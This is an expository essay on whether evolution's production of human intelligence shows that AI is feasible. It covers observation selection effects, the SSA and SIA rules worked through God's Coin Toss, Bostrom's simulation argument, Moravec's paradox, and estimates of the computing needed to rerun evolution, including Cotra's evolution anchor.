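# The evolutionary argument for easy AI and its bearing on the simulation argument

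## The two arguments and the ideas they rest on

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence (AI) is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead and already outdo evolution in some fields, can probably produce human-level AI before long. "Human-level" here covers systems that match or exceed people in virtually every kind of thinking that people care about. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both made versions of this argument, and Chalmers set out his with formal premises.

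The simulation argument, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, starts from what very advanced civilizations could do with their computers. It concludes that at least one of three possibilities is true, one of which is that we live in a computer simulation. This argument and the evolutionary argument both depend on how hard it is to make a mind, and both raise the question of what a person can infer from the fact that they exist.

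That question is a puzzle for the evolutionary argument in particular. Scientists in any evolved civilization will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet, even if it almost never does so, because the planets where it failed have no scientists. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, express the difficulty as a pair of hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, human-level intelligence develops on most planets with life. Under Hard Intelligence, it takes extraordinary luck and develops on only about 1 in 10^1000 such planets. Every evolved civilization would observe its own success under either hypothesis, so it is unclear what we can learn from ours. If Hard Intelligence were true, the human brain would be a fluke, and engineers could take little encouragement from it.

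### Observation selection effects

The puzzle is an example of an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because nobody can observe a situation without observers. Sandberg's *Observer selection effects* defines the term slightly more generally, as a correlation between a property of a thing and the observer's existence.

Ordinary sampling has the same fault in milder forms. Bostrom (2000), in *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, gives the example of a net that lets through every fish shorter than 20 cm. Someone who catches a hundred fish with it has learned nothing about the size of the smallest fish in the lake. Sandberg gives the example of Abraham Wald, a statistician who advised on where to armour aircraft in the Second World War. Engineers had counted the bullet holes on returning planes. Wald advised putting the armour where those planes had no holes,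 because planes hit in those places had not come back.

Our evidence about the evolution of intelligence is filtered because only intelligent beings can collect it. More data of the same kind will not remove this filter. Bostrom imagines asking every other intelligent species in the cosmos, by telepathy, whether intelligent life had evolved on its planet. All of them would answer yes, but we would still have no reason to think that intelligence evolves easily, because we would have asked only about planets where it had evolved.

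The success on Earth fails to separate the two hypotheses only if intelligence would have arisen somewhere under both of them. If one hypothesis implied that the whole cosmos would probably contain no intelligence, our existence would count against it. At odds of 1 in 10^1000, the observable universe has far too few planets to make even one success likely. The extreme form of the puzzle therefore requires a far larger cosmos, perhaps an infinite one, which some cosmological theories describe.

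The effect does not spoil all evidence from biology either. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* compares intelligence with sonar. Observers can exist on a planet without sonar, so if sonar were very hard to evolve, we would not expect to find it in the animals around us. We do find it, so we can reasonably conclude that it is not absurdly hard to evolve. The same inference is suspect for intelligence, because observers must have it to exist.

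### God's Coin Toss

Correcting for a known bias in the evidence requires a further rule. Philosophers have two leading rules, which give different answers.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the actual observers in your reference class, which might be humans, intelligent beings, or creatures with exactly your memories. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) divides the rule into two steps. First, you give each possible world the probability it would ordinarily have, regardless of how many people live in it. Then, within each world, you treat yourself as a random pick from the members of your reference class who exist there.

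The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence about which world is actual, so, other things equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers in your situation exist. Writers commonly use "SIA" to mean this principle combined with SSA, and that is its meaning in the calculation below.

The thought experiment God's Coin Toss shows how much the rules' answers can differ. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, one each in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, one each in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or speak to anybody else. You know all this, and then discover that your room is one of the first ten. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

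Suppose that you follow SSA and that your reference class contains everyone God created. Before you see the room number you give heads and tails 1/2 each, since the coin was fair. On heads you were certain to be in the first ten rooms (10/10 = 1). On tails the chance was 10/1,000, or 1/100. You multiply each starting probability by the matching chance:

- Heads: 1/2 × 1 = 1/2
- Tails: 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200

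The two products are in the ratio 100 to 1. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give heads a probability of 100/101. Learning the room number has therefore raised the probability of heads from 50 per cent to about 99 per cent.

Under SIA the calculation has an extra step at the start. Before you see the room number, you weight each outcome by the number of people who would be in your position, all of them ignorant of their rooms:

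- Heads: 1/2 × 10 = 5
- Tails: 1/2 × 1,000 = 500

You therefore begin at 100 to 1 in favour of tails. On learning that you are in the first ten rooms, you multiply by the same chances as before:

- Heads: 5 × 1 = 5
- Tails: 500 × 1/100 = 5

The weights are now equal, so your credence in heads is 1/2 again. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000), a defence of SIA, reaches the same answer by counting. Whether the coin lands heads or tails, you could be in any of the first ten rooms, so there are ten possibilities for each outcome.

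So both reasoners update by a factor of 100 towards heads when they learn their room number. They disagree about whether they should already have updated by a factor of 100 towards tails just because they are there.

Olum isolates this disagreement with an experiment on a very large pool of ordinary volunteers, each in a separate waiting room. In one version, the experimenter tosses a coin and picks people from the pool at random, ten for heads and a thousand for tails. A volunteer who is picked should favour tails by about 100 to 1, because she was a hundred times more likely to be picked if the coin landed tails. In the other version, the experimenter has arranged in advance to include her however the coin lands, so she learns nothing about the coin from being picked. Olum expects everyone to agree about both versions. The dispute is over which one resembles coming into existence. He thinks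 it is the random draw, because everyone in God's Coin Toss is in the same position, whereas an advance guarantee puts one volunteer in a special position that most of the others cannot share. A critic of SIA may answer that people do not exist in a pool, waiting to be picked, before they come into existence.

SSA's answer can also change with the reference class. If your class contains only people who have found themselves in rooms 1 to 10, everyone in it has your evidence whether the coin landed heads or tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms leaves the odds even. Olum illustrates the problem with chimpanzees. Suppose God creates ten humans on heads, and on tails the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees in the higher rooms. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. SSA gives heads a probability of 100/101, as before, if chimpanzees belong to your reference class, and 1/2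 if they don't. You apparently need a view about the minds of chimpanzees to judge a coin toss, even though you already know you aren't a chimpanzee.

Under SIA, the choice of reference class doesn't matter as long as the class includes everyone whose situation is indistinguishable from yours. The weight for tails is 1/2 × 1,000 × 1/100 = 5 if the chimpanzees are counted and 1/2 × 10 × 1 = 5 if they aren't. The weight for heads is 5 in both cases. Widening the class increases the number of observers but reduces the chance that any given one is in your situation by the same factor.

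The coin toss maps fairly directly onto the evolution of intelligence. Hard Intelligence corresponds to heads, with few observers, and Non-hard Intelligence to tails, with many, but nothing corresponds to the room number. If you know only that evolution produced intelligence on your planet, every other evolved intelligent being knows the same about its own planet, whichever hypothesis is true. SSA with the reference class "evolved intelligent beings" therefore gives that evidence a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, and your credences don't change. To change them, you need some finer detail of the evolutionary record that could have turned out differently. SIA, by contrast, favours Non-hard Intelligence before anyone has examined that record, which its critics regard as a good reason to distrust it.

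### The simulation argument's three options

Bostrom's argument also involves counting observers, though it needs a weaker principle than either of these. It assumes substrate-independence, the view that a mind can run on a computer as well as on a brain. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001), an early draft of the argument, assumes only a modest version of this view, that a computer would have conscious experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron. A civilization with mature technology could then run ancestor simulations, which simulate people like the civilization's own forebears in enough detail to make them conscious. Bostrom estimates that such a civilization could run enormous numbers of these simulations with a tiny fraction of its computing power.

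Suppose that a fair share of civilizations like ours reach that stage, and that a fair share of those choose to run many ancestor simulations. Simulated people would then vastly outnumber the people in unsimulated reality, the level of the world that does not run on anybody's computer. Bostrom makes the comparison exact with a short formula for the simulated share of all people with experiences like ours. His conclusion is that at least one of three things must be true:

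1. Almost all civilizations at our stage fail to reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The first option need not mean imminent extinction. As Bostrom points out, a civilization might stay near our level for a very long time before dying out, or collapse into primitive societies that never recover. The second option requires extraordinary agreement among mature civilizations, either through laws they reliably enforce or through a general loss of interest.

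The third takes an additional step, which Bostrom (2009) makes explicit in *The Simulation Argument*. He restates the third as a claim about population, that almost all people with our sorts of experiences live in simulations. He then argues separately that, if this is so, each of us should be very confident of being simulated. This step applies a principle of indifference among people who cannot tell their situations apart. If nearly everyone with your experiences is simulated and nothing in those experiences shows whether you are, your probability of being simulated should match the proportion of such people who are simulated. SSA yields this principle as a special case, but one can accept the principle without accepting SSA in general.

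The simulation hypothesis is the claim that we are living in a computer simulation. It figures only in the third option, so a person can accept the argument and reject the hypothesis by holding that civilizations die out before they mature or that mature ones have no interest in simulating their past. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, reports that people often accept his reasoning and call one option obviously right, but disagree about which one. He thinks many of them are overconfident, because he sees no very strong evidence for or against any of the three. He gives the hypothesis a "substantial probability" and generally declines to name a number, although Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, cites an earlier paper of Bostrom's for a figure of roughly 20 per cent.

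### Three links between the arguments

When Bostrom drafted the simulation argument, he granted that nobody had the hardware or software to create a conscious mind in a computer, but he expected continued progress to supply both. The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect some of that progress. If engineers can build human-level intelligence, that supports the claim that a mature civilization could run minds like ours on its computers.

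Another argument goes in the opposite direction, from simulated observers to easy AI, and it depends on SIA. SIA favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like us would exist if they were true. Simulated people with our experiences could outnumber unsimulated ones by many orders of magnitude, and such populations are easier to create if advanced AI is feasible. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA, combined with the simulation hypothesis, favours the feasibility of AI independently of what SIA implies about evolution.

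The remaining link is that if we might be simulated, we have reason to doubt the evolutionary record as evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. The case for easy AI draws on fossils, the dates of evolutionary transitions, and the brains of crows and octopuses, all of which we observe in our own world. If that world is a simulation, its apparent history may differ from the history of the unsimulated reality in which intelligence first evolved. Shulman and Bostrom meet this problem when they apply SIA to our observation of an old and apparently empty galaxy. Their reasoning depends on the observation being true of unsimulated reality, an assumption that SIA itself tends to undermine. Bostrom considers a parallel objection to the simulation argument, whose premises about computing power also come from observing the world around us.

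## How evolution is used to argue that AI is feasible

### Birds and aeroplanes

By the late 1970s, computers played chess at a good amateur level and did symbolic calculus, yet programs that interpreted camera images could do little more than check whether a screw was at the end of a shaft. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, blamed slow hardware and used evolution to argue that there was no deeper obstacle to intelligent machines.

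Moravec's reasoning starts from the number of trials that design requires. Suppose a device has twenty parts and each part could be any of ten types. Trying every combination takes 10^20 trials. But if a designer can settle four parts at a time and build on the result, five rounds of 10^4 trials are enough, or 50,000 in all. Moravec thought that this constraint applies to evolution as much as to engineers. Evolution also worked in stages, from amino acids through proteins and cells to organs, so if we find something in nature, designing an equally good one is "not an impossibly difficult task". Engineers should be faster than evolution, because they can predict the results of simple trials and share what they learn.

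He compared AI with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane. Early attempts failed because they lacked power, but once engines were strong enough, aircraft surpassed biological flight within a few decades.

The comparison with flight supports the possibility of AI better than it supports any date. People had watched birds throughout human history, but the timing of the aeroplane depended on engines. Moravec based his date for AI on computing power, the equivalent of engines. He calculated that computers were about a million times too slow to match the human nervous system, thought that the industry could close the gap in ten years, and suggested that human equivalence might follow by the next decade.

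Others in the field thought AI lacked ideas more than computing power. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), the writer, apparently Moravec's adviser John McCarthy, doubts that existing ideas would guarantee human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. He also thinks the computers of the day would be enough if programmed well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls McCarthy joking that the missing breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Evolution can't settle this dispute, because the existence of brains shows that some design works on brain-sized hardware, but not how long people will take to find one.

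Moravec accordingly pushed his forecast back by more than half a century but kept the same evolutionary premise. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have the necessary power in the 2020s, and in *Rise of the Robots* he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

### A two-premise argument

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduces the argument to two premises:

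1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did that, we can produce AI before long.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban. "AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. For this argument he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, which sets aside whether the system would be conscious.

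"Before long" means within centuries. This is much more cautious than the forecasts he cites from other writers, which range from 2000 to 2030, and it makes the second premise considerably easier to accept. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100. Unlike Moravec, he thought the main bottleneck was finding the right algorithms.

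The second premise rests on the contrast between blind evolution and engineers who can plan. Chalmers grants that one could reject it because evolution might have had help from something nonmechanical, needed a history too complex for us to duplicate, or been enormously lucky. To address such doubts, he adds to both premises the condition that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

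The addition makes the second premise easier to defend, but it moves the difficulty to the first. Almost any biologist would accept the original first premise as fact. The amended version also includes the claim that evolution did not have extraordinary luck, which its success on one planet doesn't establish. Chalmers still considered the amended premise plausible, but it is false if Hard Intelligence is true.

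### Two formal versions

Shulman and Bostrom leave the first premise as a bare historical fact and give the question of luck a premise of its own. They then distinguish two arguments, which both begin as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes, meaning that they don't need extraordinary luck to do it.

The argument from problem difficulty continues:

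3. If the task is non-hard for evolution, then building human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

Proponents of the argument take evolution's success as evidence that some programs can produce human-level intelligence on affordable hardware, and that a search can find one without absurd effort. Whether a search can do so depends partly on whether small improvements lead towards such programs, as Moravec's staged designs require. Proponents conclude that engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long, by whatever method suits them.

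A genetic algorithm is a program that imitates natural selection. It generates many candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best, varies them and repeats. The argument from evolutionary algorithms replaces premises 3 and 4 with the claim that we will soon have computers fast enough to apply, within a human timescale, as much selection as occurred in our evolutionary past. Running genetic algorithms on these computers would then produce results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

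This second argument doesn't assume that engineers are generally ingenious, but it does require an enormous amount of computing. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a straightforward repetition of evolution would remain out of reach even after another century of Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, unless engineers could make the search vastly more efficient. Anyone who can't defend such efficiency gains has to rely on the argument from problem difficulty instead.

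Both arguments fail if evolution was merely lucky. An engineer who reran the process might then have to simulate vast numbers of planets before intelligence evolved once. Even if evolution had no special luck, the argument from problem difficulty still has to show that humans can do what evolution did.

### How quickly evolution worked

One can support that step by pointing to evolution's speed. If a blind process produced intelligence in a certain amount of time, a guided one should need much less. How encouraging this is depends on the point in evolutionary history from which one starts counting.

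In 1976, Moravec chose the earliest starting point, inanimate matter, and was impressed that evolution had turned it into a technological civilization in "only two billion years", although his own chart of the process begins about four billion years ago. Starting there includes the evolution of all biochemistry, most of which engineers can skip. Shulman and Bostrom point out that computers run on electricity, so nobody has to reinvent the molecules that supply cells with energy. Developing those molecules may have been a large part of evolution's work.

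Counting from the first nervous systems instead shortens the period to less than a billion years. The AI researcher Shane Legg, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, argues on this basis that people could repeat the relevant progress far faster and with less computation. Moravec (2003) derives a rate of progress by matching robots with animals of similar ability and looking up when such animals first appeared in the fossil record. He finds that robots are retracing the evolution of intelligence about ten million times as fast as it originally happened. The best robots of 2003 were no smarter than the first tiny vertebrates, and he expected their successors to reach human intelligence before 2050. This is consistent with his rate, at which the 47 years from 2003 to 2050 correspond to 470 million years of evolution.

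The rate depends on how well robots are matched to animals, and it's hard to say what makes a robot as smart as a fish. Extrapolating the rate also assumes that the later stages will go as smoothly as the early ones. Some of what an AI designer needs may have evolved before neurons. Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom also cite, argues that the organization of the genome was a valuable development because it gave evolution a good way of representing designs.

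The shortest interval begins when the human and chimpanzee lines split, about six million years ago. Because that is less than 1 per cent of a billion years, one might infer that apes already had nearly everything human intelligence requires and that the remaining steps took few innovations. This would help only engineers who already had something like an ape's brain to improve, since it leaves open how hard it was to get as far as apes.

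All these intervals also come from a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Even a very improbable success has to happen while the planet is still habitable, so an interval can be short even if the task was hard.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec applied similar reasoning to particular abilities. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests but could hardly be given the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this observation Moravec's paradox. He explained it by arguing that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold a billion years of experience, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. He thought that reasoning is not intrinsically very difficult and that we find it difficult because we are new to it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also argued that reasoning should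 be fairly simple once a creature can perceive and move, because perception and movement took much longer to evolve.

If the explanation is right, evolutionary time roughly measures engineering difficulty, so we could expect whatever evolution did quickly to be easy for us too. This would supply much of what the argument from problem difficulty lacks.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* challenges both the observation and the explanation. According to the essay, nobody has tested the paradox, which would require a fair sample of tasks, scored for how hard they are for people and for computers. The tasks AI researchers have in mind are not a fair sample, because researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, like measuring the brightness of an image, or hopeless for both, like predicting stock prices. That leaves mostly tasks on which people and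 computers differ, where what is hard for one tends to be easy for the other, so the paradox may be a product of what researchers find interesting.

This criticism bears on the correlation between human and machine difficulty, but it doesn't directly address whether older abilities are harder to engineer. The essay's other main example, vision, does address this. Vision is a very old ability, and people used to cite it as a standard case of the paradox. Around 2012 and 2013, object recognition improved sharply when researchers trained neural networks on graphics processors. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book was published. A lack of hardware had held back progress, which fits his 1976 diagnosis better than his 1988 evolutionary explanation.

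The evidence from robots is more mixed. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) rate robots on specific tasks by their reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new settings. They find that navigation is already a commercial success, with autonomous robots delivering food in several cities and carrying goods through warehouses. Handling objects mostly works only where the surroundings are stable and the task is simple. Warehouse robots pick varied items with over 99 per cent reliability, but assembling flat-pack furniture is at an early research stage. A robot that can unlock a door with a key takes about five times as long as a person and has not been shown to work on other locks.

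That is some support for Moravec, since bodily skills remain hard. But animals were finding their way around long before any of them had hands that could turn a key, so if age determined difficulty, navigation should be the harder problem. One can object that engineers made navigation easier by using wheels and propellers, and that legs are still troublesome. For Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026), the reporter asked two leading roboticists whether their flagship humanoids could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. "Not reliably," said Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, didn't think the problem was totally solved. The objection is fair, but if engineers can choose an easier version of a task, the time evolution spent on the original is a poor guide to how long they will need.

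The robotics company Physical Intelligence explains the difficulty of physical skills by how fluently we perform them, rather than by how long ago they evolved. Because of this fluency, we can't put the skills into instructions, so a program made of instructions helps a robot no more than a lecture on swimming helps a beginner. On this account, the difficulty comes partly from relying on explicit instructions. A machine may be able to learn a skill from examples even if nobody can program it, as happened with object recognition.

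Moravec's paradox reasonably describes the contrast Moravec noticed in the 1980s between how well computers played board games and how poorly they controlled bodies. But we can't safely infer how hard an ability is to engineer from when it evolved, so the argument from problem difficulty needs other support.

### How much the argument needs engineers

Shulman and Bostrom argue that one must already be fairly optimistic about engineers to believe they can manage a task because it was not hard for evolution. The evidence for that optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Too much optimism makes the argument superfluous, because someone who trusts AI researchers to solve even problems that blind evolution cannot solve will expect them to build AI whether or not intelligence was easy to evolve.

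In a hypothetical example, three people estimate the chance that engineers will build human-level AI within some fixed period, first supposing that intelligence was not hard to evolve and then supposing that it was. Each starts 50 per cent confident that it was not hard, and evidence from biology raises this to 90 per cent.

| View of engineers | Chance of AI if non-hard | Chance of AI if hard | Overall chance before the evidence | Overall chance after it |
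|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 5% | 1% | 3% | 4.6% |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | 45% | 73% |
| Very optimistic | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 94.5% |

The same biological evidence changes the moderate's probability estimate by 28 percentage points and the other two estimates by 2 points or less. The evolutionary argument matters most to people who think engineers can do roughly what evolution can, but not much more.

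Flight is a good precedent for that moderate view, and engineers can aim directly at intelligence, which evolution never did. Other precedents are less favourable. Every species consists of machines that survive and reproduce in the wild, but Shulman and Bostrom mention building robots that could do so as a serious technical difficulty. Moravec's rule that natural things are not impossibly hard to design may still hold for such robots, but it doesn't indicate when we'll have them. Chalmers conceded in 2010 that every path to AI had so far proved surprisingly difficult, and that the failure of so many reasonable-looking predictions should change people's expectations.

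### Objections and Chalmers's retreat to emulation

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give a talk on these ideas in New York in 2009 and attacked it on his blog, Rationally Speaking. He complained that Chalmers offered no positive reasons for his premises and left it to others to refute them. The complaint applies less to Chalmers's 2010 paper, where he gives the evolutionary argument as one such reason.

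Pigliucci also suggested that human intelligence may not be algorithmic, at least not in the way computer programs are. As evidence, he claimed that machines already far exceeded the mind in computing power yet were nowhere near intelligent. Moravec's estimates contradict the claim about power, since they put the hardware for a human-level machine years in the future. Pigliucci did agree that intelligence results from the activity of a physical brain. Chalmers needs little more than that to defend the possibility of AI, because his argument doesn't require AI to be a conventional program. If brains rely on some other physical process, engineers could try to build devices that use it too, though this doesn't establish how soon they would succeed.

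Chalmers was also accused of blurring the differences between natural selection, artificial selection and evolution in a virtual world. This matters mainly for the argument from evolutionary algorithms. Natural selection favors survival and reproduction in a physical environment, whereas a programmer chooses both the environment and what counts as success. Selecting directly for reasoning could speed up the evolution of intelligence, but a simplified world might leave out whatever made intelligence useful. We can't infer which outcome to expect from evolution's success in nature.

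*The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) reports an objection from the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky. If evolution needed enough complexity to produce intelligence, we may be unable to reproduce the process artificially within the period that the argument allows. Chalmers admits that this is tricky, because hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced. He answers that artificial evolution needs to resemble that history only in the relevant respects, and could reach intelligence by quite a different route. He has no conclusive argument that those respects are simple enough to reproduce within centuries, but he would be surprised if they weren't, and he notes that artificial evolution had some strong results in its first few decades.

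Because of this worry and the one about observation selection effects, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role". His main argument is from brain emulation, the simulation of a brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that we will be able to emulate this machine before long, and that the emulation would be AI. He roughly guesses that simulating cells and their connections well would take until the end of this century. He allows another century for any remaining structure that matters, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

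Emulation avoids the problem of luck. Even if the human brain were a one-in-10^1000 accident, engineers would be copying it instead of searching for it again. But making the copy more accurate would not make it more intelligent, as Chalmers pointed out in 2010. By contrast, he thought that an evolutionary method that had produced human-level AI could probably be improved to produce something smarter.

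## The computing cost of repeating evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms assumes that computers will soon be fast enough to evolve human-level AI. Someone has to do this before anyone can improve the method that produced it. Shulman and Bostrom checked the assumption in 2012 with a rough calculation, which contains an error at its lower end.

### From neurons to FLOP

Testing the candidates usually takes more computing than any other part of an evolutionary search. To test one for intelligence, a computer would plausibly have to simulate its brain developing, learning and thinking. Shulman and Bostrom therefore set aside the world's roughly 5 × 10^30 bacteria and similar cells, which have no brains, and estimate how many neurons are alive at any one time.

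Most of those neurons belong to insects. There are about 10^19 insects, and a fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons. A honeybee has nearly ten times as many, but most small insects may have only a few thousand, so using the fruit fly's count for every insect gives a deliberately high estimate of 10^24 neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 people, who had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

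The simulation has to cover a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. To finish in one year, it must run a billion times faster than real time, so it has to do the work of 10^25 × 10^9 = 10^34 neurons running at normal speed. The total computation required then depends on how much it takes to simulate one neuron. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

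| Neuron model | FLOP per second for one neuron | FLOP per second for a one-year run | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Very simple single neuron | 10^3 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Electrically realistic neuron | about 10^6 | 10^40 | 3 × 10^47 |
| Detailed neuron in many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 3 × 10^50 to 3 × 10^51 |

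Shulman and Bostrom give the range of computing speeds as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one should be 10^34. To get 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of a FLOP per second, far less than in any model they mention.

The correction strengthens the paper's claim that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer when the paper was written managed 10^16 FLOP per second, and the paper assumes that computers gain a factor of ten every 6.7 years. At that rate, they would reach about 10^31 FLOP per second after a century, which would just meet the printed minimum. The corrected minimum of 10^34 is about a thousand times higher.

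The totals in the last column are more useful than the speeds because they don't depend on how long the simulation runs. They span a factor of ten billion, entirely because of the choice of neuron model. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) explains that this choice is hard because nobody knows how much biological detail a simulation could leave out. Brains don't do floating-point arithmetic, and a neuron's behavior is partly random and can also depend on the exact timing of signals and the surrounding chemistry. For a single human brain, the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) repeats a 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP per second and finds no consensus that would narrow it. The upper end equals about 10^19 FLOP per second for each neuron, a billion times what the most demanding model in the table requires.

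### Where an engineer could save

Natural selection favours intelligence only where it improves survival and reproduction overall. A better brain may use more energy or take longer to mature, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Much selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, as when immune systems and parasites evolve in response to each other. Organisms also keep producing mutations that have always been lethal.

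An engineer could select for intelligence alone, rule out fatal mutations in advance and give the candidates a graded series of tests. If the search got stuck on a design that no small change improved, the engineer could notice and move it to a different one. Shulman and Bostrom think it plausible that a good test of competence would take far fewer operations than simulating a creature's brain throughout its natural life.

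They say all this could save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they have no good basis for choosing between these figures. A saving of 25 orders would bring even the highest total in the table down to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, while a saving of 5 would leave the lowest at 3 × 10^36. The argument from evolutionary algorithms depends almost entirely on where in this range the true saving lies.

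### Cotra's evolution anchor

Ajeya Cotra's influential forecast, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), includes a similar calculation. Cotra asked when developers could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning software with at least as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Nobody had trained such software, so she used six guesses from biology, which she called anchors, for how much computing the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. The figures below come from *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by the research institute Epoch AI.

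| Anchor | Basis for the guess | Median total FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network that needs up to 17 minutes of experience to tell whether a change has improved it | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable settings as the human genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but with up to 12 days of experience | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
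| Long horizon | The same with up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | The activity of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes Cotra's derivation of the evolution anchor. Nervous systems appeared about 10^16 seconds ago. Because tiny animals vastly outnumber large ones, Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode worm that performs 10^4 FLOP per second. She assumed that 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time. Multiplying these three figures gives 10^41 FLOP.

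This is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range because both figures assume little computation per neuron. The best-studied nematode has 302 neurons, so Cotra's estimate for a worm works out to about 30 FLOP per second per neuron. With the electrically realistic model in the earlier table, the same worms would bring her total to about 4 × 10^45. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) objects more broadly that all of Cotra's anchors rest on a brain estimate that counts each firing of a synapse, a connection between neurons, as one FLOP.

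Cotra used the evolution anchor mainly as a rough upper limit on the computing needed. If engineers' methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, they should not need more computing than evolution did. Karnofsky defends her method on similar grounds in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard, but values the anchors as limits on when AI might arrive.

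### Why the ceiling may be too low

Sempere objects that the computer must simulate animals' surroundings as well as their brains, because a neuron's behaviour depends on what the animal senses. Similarly, a program that learns the board game Go must keep track of the board. He doesn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. The game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, while a realistic Earth could need far more computing power than any existing supercomputer has.

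In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review from a 2023 mentorship project, Ahuja and Schmidt estimate how much computation the environment would need. Running Minecraft's hardware for a billion years would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and the hardware for a simulation of the whole atmosphere would add about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible beside the 10^41 FLOP for the brains, but they cover only one world. If each of Cotra's 10^21 worms needed its own Minecraft, the worlds would need about 5 × 10^48 FLOP, tens of millions of times more than the brains. So the objection could be trivial or devastating, depending on how many creatures can share a simple world. Shulman and Bostrom are optimistic, because they expect an environment built to reward reasoning to work better than a copy of nature.

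A blogger cited by Ahuja and Schmidt estimates that simulating everything down to the atoms would take 10^60 FLOP. That seems like more than engineers would need, since most atoms in an animal's body have little to do with how well it thinks.

Ege Erdil, another critic in their review, estimates how much computing the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun could power, rather than modelling neurons. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, known as the Landauer limit. After large deductions, because real systems are less efficient and most sunlight contributes nothing to evolution, Erdil gets 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replace the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body, which lowers the figure to 6 × 10^40 or 2 × 10^40. These figures agree with Cotra's estimate but support it less than they seem to, because converting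 a brain's energy into FLOP requires first guessing how many FLOP a brain performs.

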